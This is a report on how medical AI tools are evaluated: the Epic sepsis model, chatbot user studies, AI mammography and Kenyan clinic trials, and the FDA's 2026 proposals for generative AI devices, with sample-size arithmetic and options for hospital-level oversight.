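If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than a flagged patient in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The last row matters because the model cannot score patients reliably in the first hour, before a blood count is back. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases and 54% of Emory's.

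Staff also have to deal with individual alerts, and the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Counting an alert as correct only if sepsis began within 12 hours, the researchers estimated that staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce their number but not make them more accurate. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. All four sites had retuned the model, so the study also cannot show how it performs at hospitals that skip this step.

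### How few models get an outside test

Outsiders found the faults in Epic's first model because they had a hospital's records to test it on. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm a test of that kind for only about a quarter of the 705 medical imaging studies they reviewed. Only 10 reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease.

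These were research papers, and a developer might run further tests before selling a product. The reviewers also divided the papers among themselves, so they may have misclassified a few. But a few mistakes can't explain so large a shortage, and it extends to language models. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 evaluations of language models, only 5% of which used data from real patients. A later review of 4,609 studies found 19 randomised trials with real-world data.

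### Chatbots and the people who use them

Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised study with 1,298 members of the public to measure how much a chatbot's usefulness depends on its user. They used medical scenarios and three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of them. Participants using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Sivanathan and colleagues report that these participants did no better than a control group without AI.

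Information was lost at several points. Participants did not always tell the chatbot the details that mattered, and it often failed to ask for them. Sometimes the chatbot named the right condition, but the participant gave a different final answer. When a chatbot offers several possible explanations, users have to choose among them, usually without medical training. Modest losses at each step compound. For example, if 70% of users gave enough information, the chatbot named the right condition for 80% of those, and 60% of the people who saw it accepted it, only about 34% would end up with the right answer.

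Sivanathan and colleagues give the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since the day before. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot does not ask, and it advises routine follow-up. With a complete history, similar models recognise the dangerous causes of headache almost every time. But when 80% of the information was removed from 1,000 simulated headache consultations, the share of cases in which models recognised that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

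The Oxford participants were working through scenarios, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or play it down out of fear. The result still matters outside the laboratory because people use AI when deciding whether to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

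### Newer models and the problem of the test itself

Models have improved greatly since the Oxford study. The 2026 studies most similar to it each test only part of the problem, and some show that a laboratory test can make a model look worse than it is.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's health chatbot 60 written cases based on 30 scenarios and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The chatbot recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies and too much in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

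Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the emergency figure, which came from 33 of 64 answers. The 64 answers covered four cases, each presented in 16 versions that changed details such as the patient's race or sex. The test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. In a similar asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the 25 runs with letters and in all 25 in its own words.

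Free answers did not always score better. When the team ran six models on the original 60 cases, rewritten as a patient might type them, free answers fell within the accepted range 78.7% of the time, against 81.8% for the original format. On the four emergencies, half of the free answers counted as too slow. But all of these told the patient to see a doctor the same day, and 60% of the free answers made the urgency depend on something the patient was asked to check. A patient might well have checked and gone to hospital, but a single-message test cannot measure that.

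Neither of these studies shows whether the Oxford gap has closed, because no members of the public took part. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) did involve the public. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App and compared a chatbot with minimal instructions against two versions that led users through a set series of steps before a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured versions as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and people who used those versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask.

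The result suggests that a developer can recover some of the lost information by designing the conversation better. But the researchers surveyed users straight after the chat, so the study does not show whether their appointments went better. Preparing for an appointment is also safer than deciding whether to make one, because a doctor will still see the patient.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

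AI-supported mammography did well in a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers 105,934 Swedish women whom researchers randomly assigned to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, the standard procedure. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists should read them and marked suspicious areas. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0.

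The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. These include the cancers that screening missed, so the rate tests the whole procedure against what later happened to the women. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. Chance could explain that difference, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did.

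In a breast cancer screening trial, mammography with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

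The sensitivity and interval cancer figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that there were roughly 80 interval cancers with AI and 90 without. Finding about 80 more cancers at screening therefore prevented only about ten from appearing over the next two years. Most of the others would probably have appeared later, and earlier treatment may have helped those women. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Longer follow-up could help tell these possibilities apart.

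The trial tested one version of one product in a well-organised national programme and did not report breast cancer deaths. But its design avoided the weaknesses of the sepsis model's original evaluation. The participants were women the programme normally screens, radiologists used the software in their ordinary work, and the researchers waited to see who developed cancer.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

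Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers rather than doctors. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and an internship. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first AI tool Penda gave them, which they had to start by pressing a button and choosing a type of advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits. A new version, AI Consult, ran GPT-4o in the background and checked the clinician's notes at each stage of the visit. It showed a green mark if it found no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one.

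*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to the tool. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had it rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The study has several weaknesses. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two doctors rating the same visit also agreed only moderately often on whether it contained an error. But the random assignment and blinded ratings are strengths, and the tool clearly changed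 what clinicians did.

Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 60% of patients gave no answer. The reported error rates imply that raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, yet almost everyone who answered was recovering. Many illnesses in primary care improve whatever the clinician does, so even a large drop in errors may hardly change how patients feel a week later. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of treatment, since 7.9% of those given inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones.

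Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested patient outcomes in a larger study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

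Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio of 0.77 favoured the AI group, but the plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08 included 1, which means no effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The trial is good evidence against a benefit that large, but only weak evidence against a smaller one.

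The tool did improve some of the work. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost $0.04. The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians rejected the advice in 232 cases and followed only part of it in 573. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 of the 1,000. The benefit might therefore have been larger if clinicians had followed more of the advice. Unlike those in the earlier study, they had no special encouragement to use the tool.

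Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the product was outside its remit, so Penda and its research partners collected the evidence voluntarily.

### What developers could have found before sale

Epic could have found the main faults in its first sepsis model before releasing it. Scoring the model only on the hours before doctors ordered antibiotics would have shown how much its predictions depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Reviewing a sample of patient records would have shown how well the billing codes matched actual sepsis. Testing at hospitals with many cancer patients would have shown that the model's performance varied between hospitals. Few developers were better placed to arrange such tests, since Epic already supplied record systems to hospitals across the country.

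External validation can show how a system performs on new patients, as long as the test includes difficult cases. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters where its confidence passed a set threshold. Agreement in the other encounters was 87.0%. A clinic study of AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, included only patients who did not need emergency care. That was a sensible precaution, but it means the study cannot show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency.

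Developers can also study users without putting patients at risk. The Oxford experiment needed volunteers and written scenarios, so a chatbot company could repeat it before each major release. Simulated conversations cost even less. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses four that begin with incomplete, misspelled and reassuring messages and reveal the danger gradually, to test whether the chatbot asks the important questions before it gives advice. Testing whether people answer those questions fully and act on the advice still requires human participants.

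AI systems also need to be tested with professionals, who may rely on AI output even when it is wrong (automation bias). In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions without knowing beforehand that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on it when it was wrong. Sivanathan and colleagues cite another evaluation, in Kenya, in which the AI made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians followed at least part of the recommendation in 59% of those cases, although no patient came to harm. A developer can measure this risk before sale if the test includes enough cases that the AI gets wrong, since easy cases would show only the benefit.

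### What appears only at the hospital or over time

Some things, such as the right alert threshold and how quickly blood counts come back, differ between hospitals, so a developer cannot settle them for every customer before sale. A hospital can check them before anyone relies on the model by running it silently, recording the alerts without showing them to staff. Penda did this for the clinicians in its comparison group. The four health systems that adopted Epic's second model could not run both versions silently, because their staff already depended on sepsis alerts. The best time for a silent test is therefore before a hospital turns on its first system.

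Running a tool silently does not show how it fits into people's work. At Penda, staff watching clinicians use AI Consult noticed that its advice arrived too late because many visits were sending requests to the model at once. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds. A test with a realistic number of simultaneous requests might have found the delay earlier, but it would not have shown that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when a warning was useless. Penda had to coach them to write notes during the visit. At first, clinicians using the tool left serious alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as would be expected without it. After the coaching and the technical fixes, the rate fell to 20%.

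Accuracy can also drift after a good start, as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Alerts cause some of the drift by changing what doctors do. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, researchers who define sepsis partly by those orders may count the alert as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. If early antibiotics stop an infection before it damages any organs, the same researchers will count a useful alert as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates at their four sites stayed close to earlier levels, which suggests that the new model did not distort the results much. They also note that the problem has no standard solution. A study before sale cannot measure this effect, which begins only when doctors start acting on the alerts.

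Rare harms and small benefits are also hard to detect before sale. Simulations for the Kenyan trial indicated that detecting a modest difference in events such as hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as it enrolled. Even at its actual size, the trial's results came out after OpenAI had developed better models than GPT-4o, the one tested.

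## Proposals for how much proof to require before an AI device is sold

A developer cannot find every rare harm before sale, and its product may change before a long trial ends. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking how it should handle both problems in these devices. The FDA wrote that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not describe the evidence that companies will need. It also left open whether current law would allow what the paper describes.

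The ideas could still affect reviews long before they become official policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. But from 2020, the agency was already authorising products with advance plans for changes, like the one it later approved for UpDoc. Reviewers will soon have to judge more products of this kind. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that in March 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation, which speeds up review, to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients.

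Developers usually test medical software on a representative sample of inputs. The FDA thinks a generative product may accept too wide a range of inputs for that to be practical, as Eglovitch reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). The agency's alternative follows the way the medical profession assesses doctors, who pass examinations, practise under supervision and are reassessed later, but are not tested on every case they might meet. A device would go through benchmarking, then clinical confirmation, then monitoring after sale.

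### The two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis covers what the software does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

- Information that does not direct anyone, such as a score for the future risk of heart problems
- Information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
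- Action under a health professional's supervision, such as prescribing a drug that a doctor then reviews
- Fully autonomous action

The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although it too is only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection would rank below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself, because a mistake in the stroke treatment could kill the patient.

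*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares this method with the international standard for device risk, which considers how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Less human oversight makes it more likely that an error will reach the patient.

The FDA would judge an output by what it does, not how the maker words it, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not turn it into information. This is stricter than the policy on wellness products, which lets a company avoid review by choosing its claims carefully. Reviewers would also consider where a conversation is likely to lead, since a chat that begins with general facts about insulin may end with a recommended dose. The agency is considering a higher position for patient-facing functions because patients are less able to notice a mistake. It might do the same for diagnostic tests and measurements, which even professionals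 often cannot check.

The grid would apply only to software that already counts as a medical device, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out, so it would not cover a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the three device classes.

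Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high on the grid, yet the FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin calculator without clinical testing because it was equivalent to an older one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the grid does not set a device's legal class or create binding evidence requirements. A company with a suitable predicate could therefore argue that equivalence is enough.

### The ten benchmarking elements

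Benchmarking would test the device on prepared cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements, and a developer would use those that fit the device's purpose and risk. The descriptions below follow Innolitics. The last column, which is not part of the FDA's list, gives the nearest check that a laboratory makes on its own assay.

| Element | What a test would examine | Nearest laboratory check |
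|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | How soon the device sends a deteriorating user for care, and whether it sends others needlessly | Detection limit |
| Staying within scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation draws it off its purpose, and whether it refuses proper questions | Reportable range |
| Calibration and deferral | Whether it admits doubt about contested or outdated information | Reporting that a sample gave no usable result |
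| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | Accuracy |
| Gathering information | Whether it asks follow-up questions and considers enough diagnoses | Checking the specimen |
| Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values | Accuracy |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language and users' tendency to trust it too much | None |
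| Robustness | Whether repeated runs, rewording or long conversations change the answer | Precision |
| Subgroup performance | Dialects, accents, literacy levels and demographic groups | Range of specimens |
| Agentic skills, for devices that carry out several steps | Whether it notices errors in its tools and stops for a person before an irreversible step | None |

Most of this is analytic validation, because the device works on prepared cases. Tests of communication go a little beyond that, but a simulated user may be more patient and coherent than a frightened real one.

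The developer would have to test the finished product, because its instructions, reference documents and safety filters can make it behave differently from the underlying model. The developer would also set the scoring method and pass marks before testing. Graders, including any language models used as graders, would have to be independent of the developers of both the device and the underlying model.

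Public test sets have known faults. The answers may have been in a model's training data, the best models may all score near the top, and the questions may not resemble real patients' problems. The FDA asks whether independent bodies could maintain secret test sets. Innolitics likes the idea of a common test because reviewers could compare scores across products. A common test could also expose the slow decline in performance that a chain of equivalence claims can hide, since the fifth device in the chain would be tested on the same cases as the first.

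The FDA has not said what score an AI device must reach to pass. Lenz objects that developers normally derive passing scores from a product's design requirements, but that the agency does not explain how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. The ACCE questions for genetic tests do not set a passing score either.

The comparison with doctors is weakest at this stage. A doctor who recognises meningitis in a written case can normally also ask a real patient about a stiff neck. The chatbots in the Oxford study did well on written scenarios but much less well with real users. A dangerous blind spot in one doctor also affects only that doctor's patients, while a fault in a model recurs for every user until the developer fixes it.

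### The five kinds of clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not predict performance in use, so it adds a stage of testing with real or realistic patients. It lists five approaches, from least to most rigorous, and says not every device would need a prospective study. The table applies these approaches to an imaginary device that advises adults with chest pain.

| Approach | What the developer would do | What would remain unknown |
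|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the device on past patients' records and compare its advice with who had a heart attack | What those patients would have answered if the device had asked them something |
| Shadow deployment | Run it on current patients without showing anyone the advice | Whether anyone would follow the advice |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors describe scripted symptoms to it | How real patients describe their symptoms |
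| Clinician adjudication | Have doctors judge its advice on real cases | Whether the doctors are right |
| Prospective study | Let patients use it and follow them up | Rare harms |

This stage corresponds to clinical validity, though some approaches provide better evidence of it than others. Developers can measure a device's true sensitivity and specificity with past records or shadow deployment if they find out which patients had heart attacks. Adjudication measures agreement with doctors, which has the same weakness as training a model on one radiologist's readings. Only a prospective study can establish clinical utility, and only if researchers compare what happens to patients with and without the device.

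Shadow deployment suits a sepsis model much better than a chatbot. The sepsis model can run silently for months because it needs nothing from the patient, but a chatbot can't work unless patients see its questions and answer them.

Whether a device passes also depends on what it is compared with. The FDA suggests a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or the median clinician in practice. WSGR mentions that the developer could also test the professional and the software as a team, or compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be a long wait or no care at all. If the chest-pain device missed 8% of heart attacks and a typical doctor missed 5%, it would fail against the doctor but might still save lives in a town without one.

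### How many clean cases a developer would need

The FDA asks how developers should choose sample sizes, and Lenz expects this to be the hard part. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a developer tests a device on n independent cases and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

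- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a test of 300 cases finds no serious errors, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below about 1%. Showing a rate below about 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without a serious error, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. One serious error in the test raises that last number to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. The larger Kenyan trial of AI Consult enrolled 9,691 patients, so even with no serious errors, a trial of that size could only rule out rates above about 1 in 3,200.

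A good device could fail such a test. If its true rate of serious errors is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the target, it has about a 26% chance of making at least one in 30,000 cases.

The cases also have to be independent. A developer who rewrites 300 cases in 100 ways has 30,000 transcripts, but a model that misunderstands one version of a case will often misunderstand the others. If the correlation between versions of a case is 0.5, the usual correction divides the total by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. That leaves the equivalent of about 600 cases and an upper bound of about 1 in 200. The test of OpenAI's health chatbot had a similar weakness because it included only four emergency cases.

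Developers can test fewer cases if they choose them carefully. Suppose 1 in 100 users of the chest-pain device is having a heart attack, and the error that matters is not sending that person to hospital. A random sample of 30,000 users would include only about 300 heart attacks. If the developer instead collected 3,000 past heart attacks and the device caught them all, the miss rate would be below 1 in 1,000 heart attacks, or about 1 in 100,000 users. This works only if the collected heart attacks resemble the ones users will have, and only for errors the developer thought of in advance.

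Whether 1 serious error in 10,000 uses is acceptable depends on the harm, the number of users and how often doctors make the same mistake. At that rate, a device used a million times a year would make 100 serious errors. The FDA has not proposed a maximum rate.

### Trading proof before sale for monitoring afterwards

Few developers could afford 30,000 independent cases for every version of every product. The FDA therefore asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" and rely more on monitoring after sale. It describes three kinds of monitoring:

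- The developer repeats the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model.
- Independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- The developer watches for drift, caused for example by a change in who uses the device.

Software might do some of the monitoring, though somebody would then have to test the monitoring software too.

Innolitics argues strongly for requiring less proof before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward. A study before sale covers one version and one group of patients, and a small company must pay for it before it earns anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, and it continues when the product changes. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, so it has a commercial interest in this trade, which it has promoted since 2024. But the Epic sepsis models support part of its argument,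 because their accuracy varied so much between hospitals that no single study before release could have established it.

But monitoring also requires large samples to detect rare errors. Suppose a device has a million uses a year and makes a serious error in 1 of every 10,000, and independent clinicians review 1% of its outputs. Those 10,000 cases will contain one serious error on average, and there is a 37% chance that they will contain none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the clinicians would need to review about 30,000 cases, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Over that year, patients would experience about 100 serious errors.

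Reviewers will also miss some errors. If they catch only 70% of the serious ones, finding none in 30,000 cases would show that the rate is below about 1 in 7,000. They see only the conversation, so unless someone links it to medical records, they will not know that the man with "indigestion" died the next day.

The company therefore saves mainly on the cost of collecting cases, which it gets as a by-product of sales. Patients bear the risk that a study before sale would have kept small. That exchange may be fair for a device that gives low-risk advice or serves people who would otherwise get no care, but it is much harder to defend for a device that directs stroke treatment.

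The LDT record is a warning about allowing early sale without requiring evidence afterwards, since no one made laboratories collect results once their tests were on the market. The FDA did remove many COVID-19 antibody tests within months of letting companies sell them before review, but it did so in an emergency, with a federal institute testing the products and the public paying close attention.

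Finding a fault does not by itself remove a product from use. Many healthcare organisations kept using Epic's first sepsis model for years after outside researchers exposed its faults. If the FDA authorised a device on weak evidence and later wanted to withdraw it, the agency would hear the same objection as in 2023, that hospitals had come to depend on it.

Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill gaps in the evidence for some devices, but that in practice the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Current quality rules require manufacturers to verify a product again when they change its design, but a generative device can get worse without a design change. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority. Without it, a company could take the early authorisation and then challenge the monitoring in court.

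Two conditions would make the trade safer. The authorisation could expire on a fixed date unless the company had submitted the promised results, so that FDA inaction would end sales instead of prolonging them. The agency could also limit early use. If a device harmed 1 in 1,000 patients, a first stage of 3,000 patients with full follow-up would injure about three people and have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. Releasing it to a million people at once would injure about 1,000. Both conditions have drawbacks. For example, a small company might struggle to survive on 3,000 users.

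### Changes to the underlying model

Many device makers build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company developed and can change. The device maker may not know what data the model learned from or when the supplier updates it. The FDA suggests extending its system of master files, in which a supplier gives the agency confidential information that the supplier's customers can refer to in their applications.

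A foundation model's file could describe its architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures and its results for different groups of patients, and could include a commitment to notify customers of updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Hall Render, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

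The scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose. They might file if enough device makers chose suppliers that did. A model developer that stayed out could change its product overnight, with fewer obligations to the FDA than the 1997 rule places on companies that sell active ingredients for LDTs, such as antibodies.

The device maker can protect itself to some extent. Innolitics recommends negotiating the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of changes. It also once proposed rerunning a performance test every night and comparing the results with the original benchmark to catch unannounced changes. A nightly test would quickly reveal a large change, but it is also limited by its sample size, since a test of 300 cases could easily miss a new error that affects 1 user in 1,000.

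The FDA is also considering how much control it needs over changes to AI devices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from a note in the manufacturer's own records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. An advance plan works well when the developer knows what it will change, as UpDoc did with new languages and insulin products, but less well when a supplier replaces the model in ways nobody has described.

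### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and they conflicted, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

Device makers had already opposed broad monitoring duties. In earlier comments on AI devices, their trade association AdvaMed asked the FDA to rely on existing quality rules and warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", Healthcare Dive reported. AdvaMed preferred an approach that varied with risk. It had also argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). If the industry keeps to that position, the FDA will struggle to get the monitoring that would justify weaker proof before sale.

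The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but proposes that the FDA use them to decide how much evidence a device needs, not to decide its legal class or route to market. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, asked for objective criteria and worked examples so that similar devices would get similar treatment. It warned that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories, and the history of LDTs supports that warning.

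The Chamber also opposed treating every function for patients as riskier than the same function for professionals. It contrasted a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. These tools do differ in risk, but mostly because of what they do, which the activity axis already covers. A patient is still less likely than a doctor to notice an error in the same output. The Chamber's objection to the word "competency" is more persuasive. It wants developers to report which tasks a device does reliably and which it does not, because a general label could suggest humanlike ability.

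Provider groups told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because the companies are best placed to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The American Medical Association had separately called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

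The providers are right about testing before sale, because only the developer has access to the whole system at that stage. After sale, the developer has the conversations and the hospital has the records of patient outcomes, so neither can measure clinical validity alone. The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, institutions and others. Leaving all of it to the developer would fail unless hospitals had to share outcomes.

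Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients also sent comments. They have a direct interest in the trade-off because they would use devices whose error rates were still unknown. An obvious safeguard would be to tell them that the error rates are unknown and how many cases the developer had tested.

### Regulating the hospital instead of the product

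Some researchers would give more responsibility to the institution that uses the AI. Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024) drew lessons for the local oversight of medical AI from the regulation of clinical laboratories. Jackson and colleagues (2024) proposed adapting CLIA for AI, in addition to central regulation. CLIA certifies the laboratory and holds its director responsible for every test, whoever made it.

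A hospital version of CLIA might require a qualified director, a list of every model in use and an inspection every two years. Like CLIA, it could set lighter duties for a product the hospital buys than for one it builds. Staff would run a purchased sepsis model on, say, 2,000 current patients without showing clinicians its alerts, compare the alerts with diagnoses from a review of the records and choose an alert threshold for that hospital. They would repeat the check every six months. If the hospital built the model, it would also have to show that the training data were sound and test the model on patients from elsewhere.

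This proposal would have worked well against the first Epic model, because every hospital would have had to make the comparison that exposed the model's faults in Michigan. It would also catch drift, thresholds borrowed from other hospitals, and advice that reaches staff too late. Inspectors would have a list of the models in use, and no such list now exists for models that hospitals build.

CLIA's main weakness is that it does not require proof of clinical validity, and an exact copy for AI would have the same weakness. A hospital could meet such a rule by showing that its model processed the records correctly and gave the same score each time. Any version for AI would have to require proof of clinical validity, and outside review for high-risk models, as New York State does for laboratory tests.

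Single institutions are also bad at finding rare faults. A hospital that checks 3,000 cases and finds no serious error can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 1,000. Individual laboratories missed the biotin problem for the same reason. Small hospitals have fewer cases and fewer people able to check them, so they might give up useful models or accept a supplier's figures without checking them.

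Gottlieb made a narrower proposal in 2026, for models that academic medical centres build themselves. These centres are the best candidates for institutional oversight because they have statisticians, detailed records and doctors who can see when an alert does not fit the patient, much as the hospital laboratories of 1976 did. Relying on a centre's own oversight would also spare it a full FDA review each time it retrained a model.

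But the FDA's original exemption for laboratories also suited the places where it began. An arrangement for academic centres would need a written limit from the start, for example that the model serves only the centre's own patients and loses its special status once the centre licenses it to anyone else. The limit would also need to define "own patients", because large centres now own networks of community hospitals, and a model that works in a university's intensive care unit may do badly in a rural hospital with the same owner.

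The table sets out what three versions of institutional oversight would probably catch.

| Problem | CLIA's rules copied unchanged | CLIA's rules plus proof of clinical validity | Oversight of academic centres' own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's model works badly on local patients | Only technical faults | Yes | No |
| A hospital's own model predicts the wrong thing | No | Yes, if the reviewer is independent | Only at those centres |
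| Performance gets worse over time | Only technical faults | Yes | Only at those centres |
| A supplier changes its model without notice | Perhaps, at the next check | Perhaps, at the next check | No |
| Many hospitals share a rare fault | No | Only if hospitals pool their reports | No |
| A general chatbot gives dangerous advice at home | No | No | No |

Pooling cases across hospitals would help most with rare faults. If ten hospitals each check 3,000 cases, the combined 30,000 are enough to test for an error rate of 1 in 10,000, provided that the hospitals record errors the same way and use the same version of the model.

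## Proof before release for AI systems outside medicine

Outside medicine, American agencies usually don't require a company to show them its evidence before it sells software that makes decisions about people. Hiring is a good test of the comparison with laboratories, because employment lawyers and psychologists developed their own doctrine of validity long before employers used AI.

### What makes a hiring test valid

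In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover every method of choosing workers, from written exams to software. The guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. A criterion-related study compares people's scores with how well they do the job. A content validity study shows that the test is a sample of the work itself, such as a typing test for a typist. A construct validity study shows that the test measures a trait that matters for the job.

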